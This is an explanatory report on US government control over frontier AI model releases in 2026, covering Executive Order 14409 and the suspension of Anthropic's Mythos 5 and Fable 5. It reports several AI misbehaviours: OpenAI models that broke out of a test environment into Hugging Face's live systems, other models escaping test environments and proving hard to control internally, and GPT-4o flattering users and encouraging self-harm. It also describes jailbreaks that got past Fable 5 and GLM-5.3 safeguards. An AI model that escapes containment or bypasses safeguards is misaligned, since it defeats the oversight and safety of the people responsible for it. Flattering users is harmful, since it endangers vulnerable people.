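# Government control over the release of frontier AI models, and the risk of its use for coercion

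## What does it mean for a government to control the release of an AI model?

Release control is a government's power, formal or informal, to decide whether, when and to whom a developer makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available. In the United States, developers long made those choices alone. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the two newest models of Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company. Two weeks later, its rival OpenAI limited a new model to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Supporters of release control want to keep dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computer networks, from spreading. Critics respond that a government can pressure any company that needs its permission, and that officials who get a model before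 everyone else may temporarily have capabilities nobody else has.

### Which models count

The argument is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Unlike a program built for one job, the same general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and discuss a blood test. This definition of frontier models follows the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but no definition is generally agreed. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists it alongside a narrower definition, which covers only models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and the view that the term is hype.

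Other definitions are time-based. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition, a model can lose its frontier status as better models appear, even though it hasn't changed and can still do whatever worried officials when it was new.

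To enforce a rule, a government needs a firmer way to decide which models it covers. One option is to measure the computation used in training. An American export rule of January 2025 covered privately held models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*. The next administration rescinded it four months later, before its main obligations took effect. Computation is easy to count, but *Frontier AI Auditing* gives it as an example of a measure that becomes less useful over time, and adds that a model trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one field even if it scores poorly in general. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instead relies on a classified test of cyber ability, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

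### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that "capture what the model has learned" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the model's weights on servers it controls. Customers use the model through a website or a programming interface and receive only its answers. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, and replace the model or turn it off. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, and the developer can't control what they do with them.

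*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Websites that host such files can remove them, which deters casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, but existing copies still work and continue to circulate. For a regulator, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), public weights mean that "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside".

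*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted, interface-based and downloadable to fully open, where the training data is also public. A developer may also limit downloads to vetted people, but Solaiman considered this an unreliable barrier because a vetted person can pass the file on. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

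A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse. Open and closed models are both vulnerable to jailbreaks, and reports suggest that the discovery of one set off the American action against Anthropic in June 2026. A safety classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks material it identifies as dangerous. It can protect a hosted model, but anyone running downloaded weights can leave it out.

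A government can act against a hosted model at any time, but it can act against an open-weight model only before the weights are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so even a fully effective order against a hosted model may hold back an ability only for months.

### Staged release

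Developers were restricting access to their models years before governments took an interest. The first well-known case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) came with a much smaller version, 8% of the full model's size according to MIT Technology Review. A version with 355 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out about nine months after the announcement.

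OpenAI called this practice staged release and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models, so that people could study the effects of each step before the next. It also gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. One of these groups, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. When it ended, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which is equally consistent with the precaution having worked and the danger having been exaggerated. The digital-rights group EFF had objected from the start that OpenAI was hinting at danger without providing evidence. Other developers could also build such a model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA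 had trained a version five times as large. None of those groups had published a full-size copy by then, and the delay stayed effective for as long as it did because other developers also chose to hold back.

Instead of giving the public a weaker model first, as in 2019, developers in 2026 give a selected group the full model first. Anthropic gave Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to a small circle of partners under the name Project Glasswing, so that defenders could start fixing flaws before attackers had the same tool. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats this as a continuation of the GPT-2 approach and argues that what is new in 2026 is a government's claim to a preview before the partners.

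### Where in a model's life a state can act

A government may intervene well before a model's public release, as early as training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve corporate safety policies and found that eight included conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous class of abilities, whether or not the company plans to release the model. A government could make such commitments binding or take over these decisions itself.

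After training, a developer's own staff usually use the model, and a rule about release does not automatically cover that internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was a sealed test environment, and no one outside the company was using them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies deploy and contain their models. An order about access, however, can apply to a company's own staff. The Commerce Department's June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees until a second letter exempted them for one of the two models.

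The developer, outside specialists or a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department then tests the model. These tests give officials limited evidence of what the model can do. RUSI notes that developers themselves concede that many tests use harmless substitutes for the real task and that results change with the tools used with the model. The developer may then give access to selected partners, and later to the public. At both stages, a government can try to influence the date or the list of users.

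A government can still order a model withdrawn after its release if the model is hosted. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign customers from American ones, so it complied with the June order by switching off both models for everyone, including customers in the United States.

### From notice to ban

The forms of release control differ in how much of the decision they leave with the developer. They run here from weakest to strongest.

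| Form | What the developer does | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reports a model or publishes its safety plans | Nothing about the release itself |
| Voluntary testing | Lends the model for examination, if it agrees | What to examine |
| Requested delay | Holds the model back without a legal duty to do so | How long a wait to ask for |
| Selection of early users | Offers the model only to approved customers | Who goes first |
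| Licence | Waits for permission that the law requires | Whether, when and on what conditions |
| Ban | Keeps the model back or switches it off | Who may not have it, up to and including everyone |

California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, belongs near the top of the table. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to test a model before trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 combined a requested delay with a selection of early users. The company went along but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

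In practice, government controls can shift from one of these categories to another. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic what was formally a licence requirement, but it worked as a ban because the company had no licence and no way to sort customers by nationality. Shifts from weak controls to stronger ones are more common and harder to see. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, describes how a Chinese registration process turned into a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

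Licensing is de facto when no law requires developers to get permission but they wait for it anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, applies the term to the United States and judges the American framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration disputes this sort of description. CNBC's July report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes officials choosing who gets access, but it also includes a White House official's statement that the White House does not provide approvals for releases. A mandatory licence would need a statute, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out, and the executive order invokes none. But what happens to a company that declines is a better guide to a developer's freedom than the word "voluntary". A company that depends on the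 same government for contracts or export permits may expect to be penalized for declining even when no official has made a threat.

### Withholding and exclusive access

Three kinds of abuse come up repeatedly in this debate. Coercion is using a threat to make someone do what they would otherwise refuse to do. The threat can be to deny a benefit as well as to inflict a penalty, so a government can coerce a company by threatening to withhold a permit. Refusing a permit on safety grounds, with no demand attached, is not coercion, however much it harms the company. Surveillance is gathering information about people or organisations without their agreement, whether by reading what they ask a model or by using a model to enter their systems and sort their records. Blackmail is a form of coercion in which someone threatens to reveal damaging information, or to exploit a hidden weakness, that they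 have already discovered.

These abuses rely on two sources of power. A state can withhold permission or access from those who want it, or it can have exclusive access, which lets it use a capability that others, including its potential targets, lack.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) makes a similar distinction for global networks. States with authority over a network's central points can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). A state may be able to do only one of these. The United States could collect information from the internet by itself but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries out. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to frontier AI, with a handful of products and the cloud services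 behind them in place of the network, and they interpret the June 2026 order as the closing of a chokepoint. Exclusive access goes beyond the panopticon effect, because whoever has it can use the model as well as watch those who use it.

Withholding a model puts pressure only on those who want it and have no good substitute. The target must know about the threat for it to work, and each use gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. Exclusive access, by contrast, can affect people who have never used an AI model. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government that had such a model before the software makers did could warn them, or it could keep quiet and exploit the flaws. In that case, the flaws could remain unrepaired long after the model became public.

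A preview before release gives the government both kinds of power, because the developer waits while the government has the model. The preview's usefulness to the government depends on whether officials receive a supervised connection for testing or a working copy they can use for other purposes. The American framework should specify which, but the administration had still not published it in October 2026, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

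## Why would a state want to decide which models are released?

The main argument for release control is that releasing a model can harm people who had no say in the decision. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, patients suffer from a decision that the developer made and profited from. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality, and governments often respond to large ones by requiring permission in advance, as they do for new medicines. A state may also want control because its intelligence agencies can use a model like Anthropic's Mythos themselves, but the safety argument doesn't depend on that motive.

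### The 2023 case for licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early and detailed case for licensing. Its 24 authors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim, came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They worried about models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. Separate rules for sectors such as hospitals and banks would miss many such harms, because a criminal with a general-purpose model need not work in any regulated sector.

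The developer has reasons to release a model anyway. It collects the revenue and pays for only part of any damage, and if it waits, it may lose customers to a company that doesn't. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes executives who fear losing the lead if they show restraint, and notes that when one company refuses something on safety grounds, another is likely to agree to it. Anderljung and colleagues expected voluntary standards to help but not to be enough.

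Requiring a licence lets a government check a model before its release, instead of letting companies release what they like and punishing them when something goes wrong. Punishment afterwards works if the damage is modest and the company can afford to compensate the victims, but it works badly for a catastrophe. The developer may also not know everything a model can do when it releases it. Users of earlier models discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems, and customers can train a model further on their own data, which may add abilities that the original tests did not cover.

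Some releases are also permanent, because a developer can't recall weights that others have copied. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. An advanced model that year cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues suggested withholding the weights of dangerous models until developers could show that deploying them was safe, much as security researchers usually keep a software flaw quiet until the program's maker has a fix.

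Their licence would work much like the approval of a medicine, with a developer having to meet safety standards before deploying a model widely. They reserved it for the highest-risk models and warned that it could overburden developers of the models that existed in 2023. They also saw that a regulator with too few experts might come under the influence of the companies it regulates, and that licensing could entrench the largest firms.

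American legislators have since paid more attention to another of the paper's proposals, requiring developers to tell regulators more. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would turn state rules such as California's into national ones. Its main elements, as Zvi Mowshowitz lists them in *AI #179 Part 2*, include public safety frameworks, incident reports and reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. The power to hold a model back came instead from the executive branch, after a model arrived with the kind of cyber ability that the 2023 paper had warned about.

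### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic announced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of flaws over the preceding weeks that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also wrote many exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw, and did nearly all of this without human guidance.

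AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, using puzzles that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of data. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

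The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. A later version of Mythos has since cleared all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

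Anthropic's own figures are harder to judge because, as the security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the company had not published how often the model raised false alarms. If a model reports thousands of imaginary flaws, skilled people still have to sort through them. Schneier and Lie also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This suggests that withholding Mythos denied attackers less than the announcement implied, though it doesn't prove that the smaller models were as good, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it.

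A model that can find software flaws is useful for both defence and attack, but if both sides receive it on the same day, the attackers are ready first. An attacker can use a flaw on the day the model finds it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get it to every user. The defender also has to fix every serious flaw, but an attacker may need only one. Giving the model to defenders early makes up for some of the attackers' advantage.

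This was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by September 2026.

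That figure counts the flaws that participants found, but users are safe only after they install a fix. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who receive a model early therefore gain little if their updates reach users slowly.

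### Who chooses the defenders

Under Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations would get access first. Schneier and Lie thought the company was trying to act responsibly, but they objected that a private business with limited staff was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to protect. If it missed a flaw in the software of a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed would have had no part in the choice. They argued that a democratic society should not leave such a decision to a for-profit company. They expected regulation eventually, but for now they asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of performance figures and funded access for outside researchers. A government could provide all of these without gaining a veto over releases.

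Anthropic has called for the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments. But the June order against the company's models followed a dispute with the White House over how serious a security vulnerability was, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A developer can agree that someone else should have the final decision and still contest the evidence in a particular case, so a blocking power needs a procedure for settling such disputes.

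Officials can also show favouritism or make mistakes, because whoever picks the first users also decides who waits. The White House, for example, refused to let Anthropic expand Glasswing. *A Fable about the future of power*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes control over access as "a new form of power". It says it is uncomfortable for a private company to hold that power, but does not present government compulsion as an obvious improvement.

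### What a 30-day hold can achieve

Holding back one model protects less once other developers can match it. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that others commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one to two years. The interval is now much shorter. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group's cyber index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

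To compare this lag with the 30-day test in Executive Order 14409, suppose that a developer finishes a closed model on day 0 and that an open-weight model of equal cyber ability appears 180 to 210 days (six to seven months) later. Suppose also that the open-weight model's developer works independently, so holding the closed model does not slow that developer down.

| Arrangement | Defenders get the model | The public gets the hosted model | An open-weight equal appears | Defenders' time before it appears |
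|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 180 to 210 | 180 to 210 days |
| Defenders first, the public after 30 days | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 180 to 210 | 180 to 210 days |
| Government alone for 30 days, then everyone | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 180 to 210 | 150 to 180 days |

The open-weight model arrives at the same time in every row. If defenders get access first, they gain a month over users of the hosted version, some of whom may know how to get around its safeguards. If only the government has access at first, defenders lose a month of preparation, between a seventh and a sixth of the total, unless officials look for flaws and share what they find. A government-only hold is therefore useful for examining a model and improving its safeguards, but it doesn't by itself give defenders a head start.

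The result changes if rivals learn from the released model. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. If an open-weight developer depended entirely on distillation, a 30-day hold would also delay its model by 30 days, to between day 210 and day 240. The actual delay is probably between zero and 30 days.

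Other estimates of the lag are similar or shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were released in November, performed about as well on three new simulations as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held, and treats it as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. Even if a government can't lengthen the gap, it can use the time, for example by pressing hospitals and utilities to update their systems before a comparable open model is released.

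An American order does not bind a Chinese developer. In August, Z.ai announced that it would voluntarily hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The safeguards it added were weak. Fasano and colleagues, whose employer competes with Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. If the American government ever held back a model for longer than Chinese developers took to catch up, the public could download a poorly protected foreign model before it could use a better protected domestic one.

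### The case for wide release

Opponents of restricted access argue that wide release protects more people because it lets every defender look for flaws and fix them. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams rather than remain under the control of a few closed companies. Open-source developers write much of the software that large firms rely on. Commercial interest is another reason to be wary of restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to benefit if those models face greater scrutiny.

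Schneier and Lie give a more specific reason to widen access. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, so Mythos should be strongest on popular browsers and operating systems and weakest on medical devices, factory controls and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the expertise the model lacks. About fifty large organisations cannot match the knowledge of every specialist, so Schneier and Lie would give structured access to academics and experts in neglected fields. This is well short of releasing the weights, and the developer can still close an account that someone misuses. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2026, when it expanded a programme that lets qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

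How well wide release works depends on what happens after someone finds a flaw. In October 2026 software makers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, but also sees reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. Both readings fit the evidence so far. More defenders with good models will find more flaws, but they can't make a small clinic install its updates, and the Firefox experiment indicates that attackers can exploit even a short delay.

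The argument also applies better to software than to some other dangers. A company can send out a corrected program within days, but there is no comparable way to protect a population from a new pathogen. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of SaferAI's test tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military or criminal uses. A state could reasonably accept the wide release of a model that is good at finding software flaws and still want to stop the release of one that gives real help with biological weapons.

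### Models that stay inside the company

A release rule doesn't cover unreleased models, which may be the most powerful ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic itself disclosed in August that its staff relied heavily on a stronger unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding and other work, and that it had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model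 2"*, 2026).

An unreleased model can still harm outsiders, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Anthropic and Meta have separately reported models getting out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

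Strict release control could make this problem worse. If permission to release is slow or uncertain, a developer has more reason to keep its best model in-house, where it can still write code and do research. Outside researchers then can't examine the model. The developer also learns less about it, because users have often found abilities and faults that testers missed. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after it is deployed to a million people.

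They wrote in 2023 that a licence to deploy might be inadequate, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally or sell only what it produces. They proposed considering a second licence, for development, which might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins. American law already does something similar for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and for laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, which must register and accept inspections. Requiring reports on internal use, as the FRONTIER Act would, is milder because it informs officials of a risk without letting them stop the work. A development licence would do more to address these risks, but it would also give the state a say in a company's research before there was any product to release.

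## How did the US government come to decide which models are released?

The Trump administration took office promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way. It rescinded Biden-era requirements and argued that too many rules would slow innovation. By the end of June 2026, it had forced one company to switch off its newest models and had vetted the first customers for another company's. Congress had passed no law giving it that role. Officials acted case by case, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, published on 18 June, describes an approach that shaped the industry's future "without ever spelling out the rules".

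### Spring 2026: a refusal, new tests and a shelved draft

The first known intervention concerned Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders. Anthropic wanted to add more companies, and by early May the White House had told it not to. Anthropic complied, although it was unclear what legal power the White House had to refuse or what it would have done if Anthropic had gone ahead. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thought the refusal did little harm in itself but worried about the precedent, because informal decisions tend to favour well-connected companies.

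Government testing was expanding at the same time. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that on 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with CAISI, the department's testing body, so CAISI could now test models from five leading developers. Developers faced no penalty for a poor result, and the tests had not noticeably delayed releases. But the tests gave officials information they could use if they ever decided to stop a release.

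White House officials were already discussing stronger measures, and in late April they briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Axios, citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. Separately, the White House cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Publicly, a White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

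Part of the change was in personnel. David Sacks, who had led the administration's hands-off AI policy, had left that role, and chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken over his AI duties.

Trump then declined to sign a draft order because he considered it too regulatory. The leaked draft would have created a voluntary review of up to 90 days. He signed a revised version on 2 June. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* compares the two texts and finds them almost identical except that the review was cut to 30 days, a much smaller concession than Trump's remarks about the draft had suggested. The cut still matters because, if open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability, a 90-day review would have used almost half of that lead before any outside defender received the model.

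### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The signed order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Much of it concerns ordinary cyber defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and government could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. He directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

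Section 3, which covers releases, gave three departments 60 days to design a testing process and a framework for developers. The departments were the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which intercepts foreign communications) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was only one of those they had to consult.

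The process has four steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
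4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, and the order sets no period between that point and public release. A developer that followed every step could therefore release the model to the public soon after the 30 days or much later. The order also does not specify how to resolve a disagreement over the partners or what should happen if the tests reveal something alarming, and it creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

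The threshold covers only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave real help with a biological weapon would not meet it, although biological weapons were one of the main worries behind the 2023 case for licensing.

To protect developers, government access must be subject to suitable rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, disclosure and use, but the order left these rules to the framework. The rules on use are especially important because they would determine whether an agency that receives a model for testing may also use it for its own work.

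Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that the word "voluntary" appears twice in the order, once for the clearinghouse and once for the framework. But the disclaimer restricts only how officials may read section 3, and a later clause preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from using its power over exports ten days later.

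### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's newest models that June were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, explains that Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 open to the general public. This version had safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking abilities, and many users complained that these blocked too much.

Before the launch, Anthropic had testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic did not claim that Fable 5 was immune to narrower methods that extract some information in particular circumstances.

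Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The government's help with testing thus did not amount to approval, and Anthropic treated the request to pause as one it could decline.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

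The ban affected everyone because it applied by nationality rather than location. Blocking connections from abroad would have shut out an American in Paris, who could legally use Fable 5, and let in a French engineer working in Chicago, who could not. To comply without closing the service, Anthropic would have had to check its users' citizenship, and it said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

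Transformer argues that the administration knew this and used an export rule to remove the model from the market altogether. The official's words support that reading. According to Axios, the official said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which could happen within weeks. If foreign access had been the only concern, the government would have had no reason to keep the model from Americans while it improved its own defences. However, this evidence comes from one anonymous official, and the directive did not explain the security concern in detail.

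#### The disputed jailbreak

Anthropic understood that a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted the directive. Transformer reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon. Anthropic describes the technique as mainly asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also said that the government had provided only verbal evidence and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had caused harm.

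Anthropic and the administration seem to have agreed that the technique worked to some extent but disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic judged it by what it had produced, and by that measure the danger looked small. An official could reasonably worry about what it might produce if someone used it on more important software, and a demonstration on easy targets doesn't settle that question. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in getting its product back, while the government published no evidence that would have let outsiders judge the risk.

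The technique also shows why this kind of safeguard is hard to build, because defenders and attackers can make the same request. Refusing all such requests would make the model much less useful for defence, while allowing them would always give attackers some benefit.

Anthropic's broader objection was that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, monitored use to stop attacks quickly, and begun keeping customer data for 30 days to help investigate them. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. That argument is persuasive if officials apply the standard to every model, but weaker if they apply it only to models whose underlying hacking ability is unusually dangerous, because a small gap in those models' safeguards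 exposes much more dangerous abilities.

Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said the directive did not meet those standards. Transformer also accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called this version arbitrary. The administration had acted after the launch, without a formal test or an agreed threshold, against a company it was already in dispute with.

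#### The return of the models

Mythos 5 came back in part first, and the restrictions ended on 30 June, 18 days after the directive, which roughly matches the official's estimate of a few weeks. By the official's account, the date depended on how fast the government fixed its own defences. Anthropic could argue about the jailbreak and offer better safeguards, but it could not have met that condition by improving Fable 5. By contrast, a medicine company whose product fails a safety review can usually do more trials or change the formula.

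### GPT-5.6: permission by customer list

The suspension was still in force when OpenAI was ready to release its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June the company confirmed leaks that it would first offer them only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. OpenAI objected to the arrangement but described it as the best way to work with officials towards wider access. News came on 8 July that the administration had cleared the models for general release.

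In the first June case, Anthropic launched its models and then lost them, along with the work of customers who had started to rely on them. In the second, OpenAI accepted limits in advance and avoided a recall. The first case could have influenced the second even if no one threatened OpenAI. Any developer preparing a release in late June could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier and would have had good reason to comply with officials' requests.

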